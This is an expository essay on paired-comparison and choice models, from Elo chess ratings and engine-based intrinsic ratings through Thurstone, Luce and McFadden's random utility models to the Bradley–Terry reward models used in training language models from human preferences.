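Elo tested his ratings on 1,514 entrants in the twelve-round U.S. Open tournaments of 1973, 1974 and 1975. He calculated that, if the ratings were accurate, the differences between actual and expected scores should have a standard deviation somewhat below 1.73 points. The actual figure was 1.65. He also reported that 68.7% of the entrants finished within 1.65 points of their forecast, close to the 68.2% expected from a normal curve, but that mostly shows that the errors were roughly normally distributed. Comparing 1.65 with 1.73 is a better test of the ratings' accuracy.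 The close match may be partly luck, since draws narrow the spread and inaccurate ratings widen it, and the two effects could have partly cancelled out. Even so, the ratings can't have been far wrong for most of these players.

The forecasts were wrong for some players. In the same tournaments, the 127 juniors rated under 1700 gained an average of 30.8 rating points. With K at 32, that means they scored almost a full game point more than forecast over twelve rounds. The 561 adults rated over 1700 lost an average of 10.7 rating points. The juniors had presumably improved faster than their ratings had risen.

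This kind of failure supports the view that chess ratings measure something real. An organiser who calls a junior underrated is predicting that the junior will score better in future games than the rating implies, and those games can prove the organiser wrong. Nobody can show in the same way that Thurstone's students overrated the seriousness of seduction. Leaderboards that rate language models from people's votes use much the same arithmetic, but nothing independent of the voters decides which answer wins, as checkmate does in chess.

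An individual rating is a rough estimate. Elo calculated that its standard deviation is about 52 points after thirty games and still 28 after a hundred. He compared rating a player to measuring the position of a cork bobbing on water with a metre stick waving in the wind.

### Checking the moves

Elo regarded the quality of play in a single game as an abstraction that nobody could measure objectively. He suggested that a panel of experts could perhaps grade every move, as judges do in gymnastics. Chess engines, programs that analyse positions and choose moves, can now grade the moves in thousands of games.

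In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) analyzed more than 6,000 games in which both players had ratings close to the same round number, such as 2400 or 2500. They used the chess engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position, in units of a pawn. They skipped the first eight turns, which players often know by heart, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

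They then fitted a model of a fallible player to the moves in each group of games. The model has two parameters. Sensitivity, s, describes how small a difference in value the player can notice, with lower numbers for stronger players, and consistency, c, describes how reliably the player avoids bad moves. If a move is worse than the best one by δ, then

p(move) = p(best)^(1/y), where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

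and the probabilities of all the moves must sum to one. The value of δ is on a compressed scale, because people seem to care less about a given loss when one side is already well ahead. Suppose a player in a level position has only two moves, and one of them is worse by a fifth of a pawn. With Regan and Haworth's fitted parameters, a 2700 player finds the better move about 74% of the time, and a 1600 player about 67%.

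In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated 1600 chose the engine's favourite move 42.9% of the time, and players rated 2700 chose it 56.3% of the time. The figure rose at almost every step between them, although the 1800 group did slightly better than the 1900 group. The relationship also held for earlier decades. These are the percentages of moves that matched the engine's first choice:

| Rating | 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
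|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| 2500 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 53.1 |
| 2400 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 51.8 |
| 2300 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

In later work, Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, converted the fitted parameters into a single number, the intrinsic performance rating:

IPR = 3571 − 15413 × expected error per move

The expected error is how much a player with those parameters would lose per move, on average, over a fixed set of positions. An error of 0.0572 gives an IPR of about 2690. The three researchers fitted the formula to games from 2006 to 2009, so it had to agree roughly with the ratings of those years. The earlier games are a better test. In the late 1970s, players rated 2500 had an IPR of 2559, and players rated 2300 had an IPR of 2277.

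Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, gives a practical reason to look at moves as well as results: even a professional may play only about 50 games a year. Those games contain well over a thousand decisions. However, the IPR of one player in one event is unreliable. At the 2011 Canadian Open, one player whose results corresponded to a rating of 2522 had an IPR of 2151, and another whose results corresponded to 2622 had an IPR of 2964. Across the 32 players with an IPR, the average IPR and the average rating based on results differed by only 31 points.

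The method has two limitations. At the depth Regan and Haworth used, the engine probably played at a level between 2650 and 2700, so it was no stronger than the best players it was grading. The model also measures how well players solve their own problems and gives no credit for creating difficult problems for an opponent, so a player who is good at this might win more often than their IPR suggests.

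Even so, Thurstone had no independent check like this. A player's results and the engine's evaluations of the player's moves come from quite different procedures, so it would be a strange coincidence for them to agree this well if there were no such thing as playing strength.

### Ratings and their pools

The numbers on the rating scale are set by convention. Elo placed strong amateurs at 2000 because chess players were already used to that figure, and he wrote that only differences on the scale had real significance.

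A rating is also relative to a pool of players who play one another. The same 32 players at the Canadian Open averaged 2495 in Canadian ratings and 2400 in FIDE ratings. Regan and his colleagues concluded that the FIDE ratings were too low for the players' skill. The usual explanation is that Canadians could seldom play in FIDE events.

The overall level of ratings in a pool can also drift. Elo explained this by tracking the points that enter and leave. Suppose a beginner joins at 1200, improves, and retires at 1800. The extra 600 points came from opponents, and they leave the pool when the player does. If most careers go this way and officials add no new points, ratings must gradually fall, even for players who are as good as ever. Elo compared administering ratings to managing a currency.

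People disagree about whether ratings have inflated partly because they mean different things by inflation. Ratings have inflated in the sense that a 2700 rating no longer marks a likely challenger for the world title. No player had that rating in 1981, but 45 did by the time Regan and his colleagues wrote. However, the engine evidence suggests that the newer 2700 players choose moves at least as well as the old champions did, so ratings don't seem to have inflated in the sense that the same rating now reflects weaker play.

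At the lower end of the list, the problem was deflation. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023) reports that actual results fell increasingly short of the forecasts after 2008, by up to 15% in 2021 to 2023, mostly in games involving players under 2000. According to *FIDE Mathematician Proposes Changes To Improve Rating Accuracy*, the statistician Jeff Sonas estimated that players listed between 1000 and 2400 really differed by only about 1,000 points. FIDE adopted changes in March 2024, and Sonas (2024) says in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* that he had suggested most of them.

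ChessBase gives FIDE's main correction as an increase of 0.40 × (2000 − rating) for players rated below 2000. A player at 1000 went up to 1400, and a player at 1500 went up to 1700. Gaps between players below 2000 shrank by two-fifths, so a 200-point gap became 120 points, and the favourite's expected score fell from 76% to 67%. About 350,000 people were eligible for extra points, according to *FIDE Adds Rating Points To More Than 300,000 Players*, and the increase did not depend on any improvement in their play.

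This episode supports both sides of the argument about realism. Officials could change a large part of the scale by decree, which they could not do with a physical measurement such as height. But they did so because the old ratings predicted results poorly, and Sonas's correction would have removed almost all of the discrepancy between predicted and actual results from 2017 to 2019.

Drift is also hard to diagnose from the ratings alone. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) reports that the average rating was still declining in June 2025 and attributes this to flaws in the system. But it also reports that about 3,500 new players were joining every month. If most of them were weak, the average would fall even if every rating were accurate.

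### When one number is not enough

Giving each player a single rating assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, a property called transitivity. It also assumes that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. Bertrand and his colleagues call this second property additivity, and a game can be transitive without being additive.

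They illustrate the difference with three players. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. The ordering is transitive, with A first and C last. But in a balanced tournament with one game per pair, A can expect 1.10 points and B 1.40, because B scores so heavily against C. By Zermelo's result, the fitted ratings must rank the players in order of total score. B ends up about 77 Elo points above A, and the model predicts that B will win 61% of games against A, when B really wins 45%.

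Bertrand and his colleagues treat this as a failure to rank the players correctly. That is fair if strength means beating each opponent more often than not. But a tournament organiser would give B the prize, so it isn't obvious which player is stronger. Thurstone's students produced a similar conflict with their votes on homicide and rape.

The paper's solution is to give each player a second number, v, for consistency:

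P(A beats B) = σ(v(A) × v(B) × (u(A) − u(B)))

Here u is strength. The higher a player's v, the more reliably that player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Thurstone allowed for much the same variation by giving each item its own dispersion. In games with real cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors, v can be negative for some players, and then u no longer ranks them.

Bertrand and his colleagues tested whether real games are transitive, using 4.7 million online chess games among more than 40,000 strong players and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, among 20,000 players. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, every fitted v was positive, so the fitted results were fully transitive. The StarCraft II results were less transitive, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times.

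They also hid a fifth of the results in a range of games between computer programs. Their method generally predicted the hidden results better than the Elo score did, and the improvement was largest in cyclic games such as Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields. In an artificial game that was a quarter Elo and three-quarters cyclic, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.063 to 0.012. When the game was three-quarters Elo, the error fell only from 0.0100 to 0.0098. A single number therefore seems to predict results almost as well in games that are close to Elo's model, and chess is probably one of them.

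Additivity may still fail in chess when the gap between players is very large. The grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja, one of Regan's co-authors, objected to a FIDE rule change in 2025 partly because, he argued, Elo's formula consistently underestimates the weaker player's chances in such games (*FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*). Errors in the ratings could produce the same pattern, though, because a very large gap in ratings is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

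### A disposition to win

A chess rating estimates a player's tendency to win against a given population of opponents. This tendency is real in the sense that the player has it between tournaments, it changes slowly enough to support forecasts, and it shows up in the player's moves as well as in the results. Unlike weight, though, it depends on who the opponents are. If they all improve and the player doesn't, the player will lose more often without playing any worse.

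Results alone cannot reveal an improvement that all players share, because win rates would stay the same. For example, Elo fitted ratings to 342 games played from 1846 to 1862 between Paul Morphy, the outstanding player of the 1850s, and eight contemporaries, then added 2000 points to estimate where they would fall on the modern scale. This gave Morphy a rating of 2695, the level of a contender for the world championship, although Elo cautioned that the games covered too long a period for the figures to mean much. Regan and his colleagues used a chess engine to examine the moves in 59 of Morphy's most important games and estimated his rating at 2344. Morphy may well have dominated his contemporaries as much as a rating of 2695 implies, even if the quality of his play was only at the 2344 level.

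## How did the same model come to describe consumer taste?

A player's next tournament can show that a chess rating was wrong, but purchases offer no such obvious check. If a shopper buys tea instead of coffee, the shopkeeper may be surprised but would hardly call it a mistake. Economists now describe purchases with much the same formulas that chess federations use for games. They took the formulas from psychology and gave the noise term in them a different meaning.

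### Hats, shoes and overcoats

In 1931, Thurstone applied his methods to a central idea in economics, the indifference curve, which joins all the combinations of two goods that a person finds equally attractive. He gave one person a long series of hypothetical choices between bundles, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, or six hats and nine pairs. He used the answers to estimate how the person traded hats against shoes and hats against overcoats. He then used those estimates to predict the curve for shoes and overcoats, and the prediction fitted the person's choices fairly well.

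Economists were hostile to the work, with Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen criticising it in 1936 and W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman in 1942. They objected that the choices were hypothetical, that indifference is hard to observe, and that the experiment did not control for income and prices. Wallis and Friedman also argued that people in an artificial situation cannot know what they would really choose, so they may, in good faith, adjust their answers to fit a plausible but spurious pattern. This worry is reasonable, because a smooth curve could reflect either what the person wanted or a rule the person hit upon halfway through the questions.

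In his 1952 lecture, Thurstone said that psychologists had long been able to measure utility by experiment, but that economists had only recently taken an interest. His economist friends were divided, and some insisted that economics could never be an experimental science.

The lecture also describes an experiment, then in progress, to find the zero point that ordinary comparisons do not determine. Several hundred people chose between possible birthday presents, and also said whether they would rather have presents A and B together or present C alone. Suppose the ordinary comparisons put A at 1, B at 2 and C at 4 from an arbitrary zero, and people split evenly between C and the pair. If the utilities of two presents add, the pair and C must have equal utility, so every value has to rise by 1, giving 2 + 3 = 5. Thurstone expected utilities to add well enough for a choice among four or five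 different objects.

### Predicting what people order

The same lecture reports a test of whether scale values could predict choices. Several hundred men rated forty foods in less than five minutes, ticking one of nine phrases to show how much they liked or disliked each one. They also ticked what they would probably choose from each of sixteen menus, including several lists of desserts and entrées.

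Thurstone used only the ratings to predict the share of the men who would pick each item, 56 shares in all. The largest error was 8 percentage points, on a menu that offered only roast beef and fried chicken. The next largest was between 3 and 4 points. The ratings of both dishes fell in the top two categories, and Thurstone blamed the 8-point error on the coarseness of the scale.

This was harder than ranking the foods by popularity, because a food's share depended on the other choices. Vanilla ice cream, for example, appeared on several dessert menus with different alternatives. However, the men chose on paper and weren't served the food, so the experiment shows only that one set of answers can predict another. A man who exaggerated his liking for fried chicken in the ratings may well have done the same when choosing from the menu.

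### Pork roasts

Bradley and Terry also worked on food. Their 1952 paper contains a small tasting trial, which Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recounts, adding that his own interest in the method came from sensory testing. Two tasters compared pork roasts from pigs raised on three diets, and each taster judged every pair five times. These are the numbers of comparisons that each diet won:

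| Diet | First taster | Second taster | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

With the results combined, the diets look much alike, and chance alone would produce differences at least this large nearly 60% of the time. But the combined scores describe neither taster, because the second taster's favourite was the diet that the first almost always rejected. Chance would produce a disagreement that sharp only about once in seventy trials. Both probabilities are approximate, since there were only thirty tastings.

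The experimenter still has to decide whether the two tasters liked different pork or one of them had a poor palate, and the decision depends on what the panel is for. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, distinguishes several kinds of panel. To detect whether a new insecticide affects flavour, an experimenter wants three to ten good judges who can repeat their judgments, whether or not they like the same things. Experimenters often choose these judges by giving candidates three samples, two of them identical, and asking for the odd one out. To find out what consumers prefer, the experimenter needs a large, untrained panel that represents the market. Official graders try to apply one absolute standard for years, which they can't do just by comparing today's samples with each other.

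The arithmetic is the same whether the comparisons come from trained judges or from shoppers. The experimenter has evidence that trained judges can detect something in the food, but nobody has tested the shoppers' palates, because the experimenter wants to know what they will buy.

### From a wavering judge to an uninformed analyst

Before the 1960s, economists usually reasoned about a single representative consumer. The American economist Daniel McFadden shared the Nobel prize in 2000 for changing this. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2000), he recalls that when real behaviour departed from the theory, economists blamed errors in the data rather than unobserved factors within or across people.

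Jacob Marschak, another economist, introduced Thurstone's model to his profession in 1960 and gave it the name random utility. A random utility model divides the utility of each option into two parts:

U(i) = v(i) + ε(i)

Here v is the part the analyst can account for, and ε is the rest. The chooser takes the option with the largest total.

Thurstone treated ε as a fluctuation in a single judge's mind. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that fixed differences between people can give the same probabilities. Suppose commuters take the train on 75% of trips and drive on the rest. Each commuter's feelings might change from morning to morning and favour the train three times in four, or three-quarters of the commuters might always prefer the train and the rest always prefer to drive. An analyst who sees one trip by each of many commuters can't tell the two cases apart.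 Economists found the second more appealing because every commuter in it has fixed preferences and acts on them consistently.

Thurstone had allowed for differences between people when he applied the law of comparative judgment to groups, but economists made these differences their standard explanation for the noise in choices. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) contrasts psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce, who treated individual choice as inherently probabilistic, with McFadden, who treated it as determinate and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know. A commuter, for example, knows about unrecorded attributes of a route, such as a steep hill on the way to the station, and about their own tastes, such as a dislike of crowds, but the analyst doesn't.

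This account can be tested. Suppose everyone has a fixed ranking of A, B and C. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each person agrees with at most two of those three statements, and the percentages of people who agree with each one can add up to no more than 200%. If 70% of people choose A over B, 70% choose B over C and 70% choose C over A, the total is 210%, so fixed rankings cannot explain the choices. If each figure is 60%, the total is 180%, and fixed rankings can explain them. But the majority preferences still run in a circle, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce them, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

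### Luce's axiom and the logit

Luce's choice axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns only the choice probabilities and not what produces them. If every option has a positive strength, the axiom gives

P(i) = strength of i / total strength of all the options on offer

If two options have strengths of 3 and 1, the first gets 75% of the choices. Adding a third option of strength 2 changes the shares to 50%, 16.7% and 33.3%, but the odds between the first two are still three to one.

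The same formula follows from random utility if the noise terms are independent and have a Gumbel distribution:

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

Suppose the utility of option 1 comes to exactly u. The chooser takes it if all the other options fall below u, and for option j the probability of that is exp(−exp(v(j) − u)). Multiply these probabilities together for all the other options, and then multiply by the probability density of option 1 at u, which is exp(v(1) − u) × exp(−exp(v(1) − u)). The double exponentials combine into one, because their exponents add:

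exp(v(1) − u) × exp(−S exp(−u)), where S = exp(v(1)) + exp(v(2)) + …

It remains to integrate over every possible u. Substituting t = exp(−u) leaves exp(v(1)) times the integral of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. So

P(1) = exp(v(1)) / S

This is the multinomial logit, and it is Luce's formula with exp(v) as the strength. With two options it is the Bradley–Terry model.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed when Luce's axiom implies that the noise is Gumbel. Paired comparisons can't establish this, because some other, strange distributions give exactly the same results for pairs. When people also choose among three options, the Gumbel distribution is the only one that agrees with the axiom, provided that the noise terms are independent and identically distributed.

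Yellott found that a weaker assumption also leads to Gumbel noise. Someone may choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, or from ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. Among models of this type, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. With normal noise, the chance of choosing the best-liked drink would rise with the number of servings. But the example treats every identical cup as a separate option with independent noise, which leads to implausible predictions when only one of the drinks is duplicated.

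### Putting a price on attributes

Other researchers had used multinomial logit models before McFadden, but the Academy credits him with deriving the model, in a 1974 paper, from an economic theory of how a population chooses. In his conditional logit, v is usually a weighted sum of measured attributes, and the analyst estimates the weights from people's choices.

Suppose the weights for a journey to work are −0.5 per dollar and −0.05 per minute. A bus that costs $1 and takes 40 minutes has v = −2.5. A car trip that costs $3 and takes 25 minutes has v = −2.75. The difference of 0.25 gives the bus 56% of trips. If roadworks make the bus ten minutes slower, its share should fall to 44%. The ratio of the two weights implies that commuters will pay 10 cents to save a minute, or $6 to save an hour.

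Because the weights belong to attributes, the analyst can apply them to an option that isn't available yet. Market researchers use the same idea in conjoint analysis. They describe imaginary products as combinations of attributes, such as coffees that differ in price, roast and packaging, and ask people to choose between them. If a dark roast adds 0.6 to utility and each extra dollar subtracts 0.5, the dark roast is worth $1.20 to buyers on average. A manufacturer can then look for the best combination, even if it was not in the survey.

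Best–worst scaling gets more comparisons from each question by showing people several items and asking which is best and which is worst. If someone picks A as the best of four items and D as the worst, those two answers settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. The method also avoids rating scales, which people use in different ways. Bradley had noticed that some tasters spread their scores over the whole scale while others kept to one part of it. He also quoted two food researchers who found that a large average difference between two samples shrank when they added a third, better one. They called such a scale a "rubber yardstick".

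### Strong tastes or little noise

Because the unit of the scale is arbitrary, the estimated weights depend on the noise as well as on people's tastes. Imagine a second city where commuters have the same tastes, but the analyst's records leave out more of what matters to them, so the noise is twice as spread out. Both estimated weights will be half as large, at −0.25 per dollar and −0.025 per minute, and the bus's predicted share in the original example will fall from 56% to 53%. Someone who compared the weights might conclude that people in the second city care only half as much about time and money.

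The ratio of the weights is still 10 cents a minute, so economists usually compare such ratios across groups instead of the weights themselves. If all the weights in one group are the same multiple of those in another, a difference in noise is the simplest explanation. If only the weight on price differs, the groups probably differ in taste. But choices alone can't show whether one group cares twice as much about everything or its behaviour is half as noisy.

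Bradley described a similar problem in taste panels. When a panel finds no difference between two products, the products may taste the same, or the judges may be unable to taste the difference. An experimenter can check the judges separately with samples known to differ. A shopper's preferences can't be checked this way, because there is no known difference to test them against.

### Red buses and blue buses

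Luce's axiom fails most clearly when two options are near copies of each other. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The odds between car and red bus were even, so under the axiom they must stay even. The odds between the two buses are also even, because they are equally attractive. The logit therefore predicts that a third of commuters will drive and a third will take each bus, which means that a third of the drivers will switch to a bus. It is much more plausible that half of commuters would still drive and a quarter would take each bus.

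McFadden made the same point with a pony and two bicycles, and showed that changing the shape of the noise does not solve the problem. The problem affects any model in which an option's chances depend only on the average utilities of the options, because such a model cannot represent the fact that the two buses appeal to the same people. The logit wrongly gives each bus its own independent ε, when a commuter with an unrecorded reason to like the red bus almost certainly has the same reason to like the blue one.

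Analysts keep using the axiom partly because it is convenient. If it holds, they can estimate the weights using only the people who picked one of two particular options. Jerry Hausman and McFadden turned this into a test in 1984. An analyst estimates the weights from the full set of options and again from a subset, and a systematic difference between the two estimates is evidence against the axiom. One remedy is the nested logit, which allows the noise of similar options to be correlated. An analyst could, for example, treat the commuter as choosing first between car and bus and then between the buses.

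Thurstone's lecture gives a related example from politics. Some voters adore one candidate and others hate that candidate. A second candidate arouses only mild feelings but is equally popular on average. In an election between the two, each gets half the vote. If a third candidate just like the second enters, the divisive candidate still gets about half the vote, and the other two get about 25% each. This is because voters who like the divisive candidate nearly always like that candidate best, and the rest split between the two mild ones. Thurstone observed that a divisive politician could gain by bringing in the third candidate.

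The divisive candidate's share approaches one half as the spread of voters' feelings about that candidate grows relative to the spread for the others. If voters' feelings are normally distributed and independent, and the spread for the divisive candidate is five times as wide as for the others, the shares are about 46%, 27% and 27%. With equal spreads, each candidate would get a third. In both cases, all three candidates have the same average score and any two would tie head-to-head, so neither the averages nor the paired comparisons determine who wins the three-way election.

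In an even simpler example, half of a population ranks three options A, B, C, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, so all three options have the same Bradley–Terry score, even though A and C each get half of the choices and nobody picks B when all three are available.

Differences in taste also affect what a shop should stock. Thurstone warned a shopkeeper against ordering the twenty or thirty most popular necktie patterns, because some customers would find many ties they liked equally well and others would find none. He suggested taking the most popular pattern, setting aside the customers who chose it, finding the favourite pattern of those who remained, and repeating this until another tie would please hardly anyone new.

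### Mixed logit

The mixed logit deals with taste heterogeneity by giving different people different weights. The analyst specifies a distribution of tastes, calculates the logit probability for each kind of person, and averages over the distribution:

P(i) = average over tastes α of [exp(v(i, α)) / Σ exp(v(j, α))]

Suppose half of commuters value driving 4 units above either bus, and the other half value either bus 4 units above driving. When only the red bus runs, 50% of trips are by car. After the blue bus is added, 96.5% of the first group and 0.9% of the second drive. The overall shares are about 49% for the car and 26% for each bus, close to the sensible answer. These population shares violate Luce's axiom even though each commuter's choices obey it.

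McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. But an analyst who picks the wrong distribution of tastes can still get a wrong answer.

Repeated choices help separate stable tastes from noise. Suppose an interviewer asks commuters twice how they would travel, and 75% choose the train each time. If their tastes are fixed, all of them will give the same answer both times. If each commuter instead has a 75% chance of choosing the train whenever asked, and the two answers are independent, 62.5% of them will give the same answer both times.

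### Forecasting the trains

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco area was building a new electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit, or BART. McFadden saw a chance to test his model on a form of transport that local people had never used. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, describes how his team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, forecast how they would get to work once the trains were running, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. These are the shares of journeys to work, in percent:

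| | BART | Bus | Carpool | Driving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 6.3 | 14.9 | 22.9 | 55.8 |
| Actual | 6.2 | 12.2 | 21.7 | 59.9 |

The official forecast that BART would carry about 15% of work trips was loosely based on a "gravity model", which predicts the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART's own early forecast of total ridership for 1975 was 258,500 riders, about double the 131,400 who actually rode.

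McFadden's forecast for BART was almost exact, but he wrote that his team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. They had also predicted too many bus passengers and too few people driving alone, the latter by 4.1 percentage points. The red-bus problem would produce errors in this direction, because a logit assumes that a new train will draw passengers from cars and buses in proportion to their existing shares, when it probably takes a larger proportion of bus passengers than of car users. We can't tell from the shares alone whether this caused the errors or whether the team had misjudged how people felt about walking.

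Despite these errors, the forecast was a serious test, because the team had committed to its figures before the trains ran and those figures could have been badly wrong, as the official ones were. The result supports the claim that weights estimated from existing journeys also apply to a new kind of journey, but it is much weaker evidence for the economists' account of the noise. Commuters with fixed but varied tastes would produce the same shares as commuters whose preferences changed from morning to morning, so a correct forecast of the shares cannot show which kind the San Francisco commuters were.

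ACCESS Magazine reports that few later forecasts for railways in other American cities came close to the actual numbers, although planners had access to McFadden's published models. It mentions overly optimistic projections, so the errors may have come more from the planners than from the models.

### Why the chooser is the authority

In a random utility model, utility is whatever the chooser maximises. If someone chooses A over B, A has the higher utility for that person. To say that the person should have chosen B, an analyst needs a standard of value from outside the model. This is the purest form of the taste reading, and it holds partly by definition.

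Economists also have a practical reason to defer to choosers. The noise term consists largely of things choosers know and analysts don't. A commuter who drives when the train is faster may have to take a child to school on the way. If 25% of commuters drive even though the train scores higher in the model, the natural conclusion is that they have reasons missing from the data. Commuters also live with the results, so they have a motive to choose well.

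Even so, their authority has limits. A commuter is the authority on how unpleasant it is to stand for half an hour, but not on how long the train takes. Someone who drives only because they mistakenly believe the train takes two hours has made an error by their own standards. McFadden accepts that perceptions control choices and that context can change perceptions. For example, people respond more strongly to a parking charge than to the wear on their car, although both cost them money.

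The behavioural objection is that people often have no settled preference until someone asks them, and that they construct one partly from the question. In an experiment Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a larger prize. Yet when the same people priced each bet, they often gave the second a higher price. If they had a fixed utility for each bet, both procedures should have put the bets in the same order. Random noise can't explain the difference, because the reversals mostly went in the same direction.

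Economists have often replied that markets punish inconsistency. If someone's preferences keep reversing, a clever trader can sell them the same things over and over at a profit. McFadden thinks this happens in some very active markets, such as financial ones, but not everywhere. He puts more weight on the rules people adopt to protect themselves. His example is a wine map, inspired by a brochure from Saint-Émilion, on which an optical illusion makes the commune look closer to Bordeaux than Margaux is, although the distances are equal. He doubts the illusion brings Saint-Émilion any extra visitors, because people planning a trip learn to add up the distances.

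If that is right, choices should be most informative where people have had practice. Someone who travels to work every day has had many chances to learn how much they mind waiting for a bus. McFadden concedes that perceptions are least stable when the options are unfamiliar or involve probabilities. Yet he reports that researchers now forecast demand for new products much better by asking people about well-structured hypothetical choices, which is close to what Thurstone did with hats and shoes. Those forecasts can be checked against later sales. Where there are no sales to check against, Wallis and Friedman's objection is much harder to answer, because respondents can give consistent answers about something they had never wanted or thought about before the survey.

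## What did reward modelling take from each tradition?

Psychologists, chess federations and economists all use the same equation as reward modelling, so which tradition it follows is better judged by what the early researchers cited, what they told labellers to look for, and what they did when a labeller disagreed with them. On that evidence, their practice was closest to the trained panels and official graders that Bradley described in the food industry. The researchers wrote down a standard, taught labellers to apply it and, in the best-documented case, checked the labellers' answers against their own. But they usually called the answers "preferences", which suggests consumers choosing for themselves.

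### Three citations in one passage

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. In reinforcement learning, an agent normally learns to maximise a reward from its environment, such as points in a game. The researchers withheld this reward and blacked out the score on the screen. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned from these choices to assign a reward to every moment of play, and the agent learned to maximise those rewards instead. A clip's score was the sum of its rewards, and these scores went into the Bradley–Terry formula.

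The passage that introduces the formula cites three sources for different purposes. Bradley and Terry provide a method for estimating scores from pairwise preferences. The "Luce–Shepard choice rule", named partly after the psychologist Roger Shepard, describes people as choosing each option with a probability proportional to its strength. Elo's chess ratings provide an analogy, because a reward gap predicts which clip a person will choose just as a rating gap predicts who will win.

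None of this implies that the reward measures anything beyond the choices. The paper cites neither Thurstone nor McFadden, although its definition of success resembles an economist's. Under that definition, a reward function generates someone's preferences if that person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward.

Lambert traces the word "reward" to a separate source, research on animal behaviour, and notes that reinforcement learning usually assumes a stable reward that defines the goal. In a video game, for example, the points define the goal, so nobody asks whether they are correct. A learned reward plays the same role in the algorithm, but it is only an estimate.

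### Answers at random

Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula that shows how they thought about labellers. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. If the ordinary formula gives a probability p, the adjusted probability is

0.9p + 0.05

A prediction of 75% drops only slightly, to 72.5%, but the prediction never rises above 95%, however large the gap between two clips.

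The ceiling matters when a labeller makes a surprising choice. Suppose one clip's score is 10 higher and the labeller picks the other clip. Under the ordinary formula, the loss is about 10, and the answer pulls the two scores together about as strongly as any single answer can. With the adjustment, the loss is only about 3, and the answer hardly moves the scores.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that people have a constant probability of making an error, however large the difference in reward between two clips. This treats labellers as fallible observers, who might press the wrong key even when one clip shows the player's ship exploding. An economist who found that 5% of commuters drove however good the train was would probably assume they had reasons for driving, and would not want a model to discount those reasons.

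The adjustment is still compatible with reading the scores as measures of taste, because people can fail to choose what they prefer. A shopper can pick up the wrong coffee by mistake even if no coffee is objectively better than another. The instructions to labellers are better evidence of what the researchers wanted.

### Where better things happen

The contractors had to choose the clip in which "better things happen", and the instructions defined "better" for each task. For a hopping robot, the first priority was moving to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. For Atari, contractors had to play the game for five minutes before judging clips. In one version of the instructions for the driving game Enduro, passing other cars was good. In a second version, contractors had to favour an agent that stayed level with the other cars, so passing them was a fault. Both versions required contractors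 to judge by the stated goal, regardless of whether they enjoyed watching cars overtake.

The games also had real scores, which allowed an independent check. Christiano and colleagues built an artificial labeller that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On most Atari games, human answers trained the agent about as well as the same number of artificial ones, or slightly worse. The researchers suggested human error and inconsistency between contractors as possible reasons for the worse results. A labeller could be wrong about which clip had the higher reward, much as someone can be wrong about which of two weights is heavier.

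However, human answers sometimes worked better than the official reward. In Enduro, labellers gave credit for progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed one trained by a standard method on the game's own points. The labellers seem to have judged how well the agent was playing before it affected the score.

The method was meant for tasks with no official score. The researchers taught the hopping robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons themselves, which took less than an hour. They had no standard for a good backflip except their own idea of one.

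### The quality "we wanted"

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Labellers chose the best of four passages, and the reward model predicted their choices with the multinomial logit. The paper cites Christiano and colleagues but not Bradley and Terry, Luce or Elo, so the equation was already a standard tool that researchers could use without justifying it from psychology or chess.

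In two of the tasks, labellers chose the story continuation that was most "positive and happy" or most vividly descriptive. They had to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The reward model learned this rule so thoroughly that when a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the text fluent, the language model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening.

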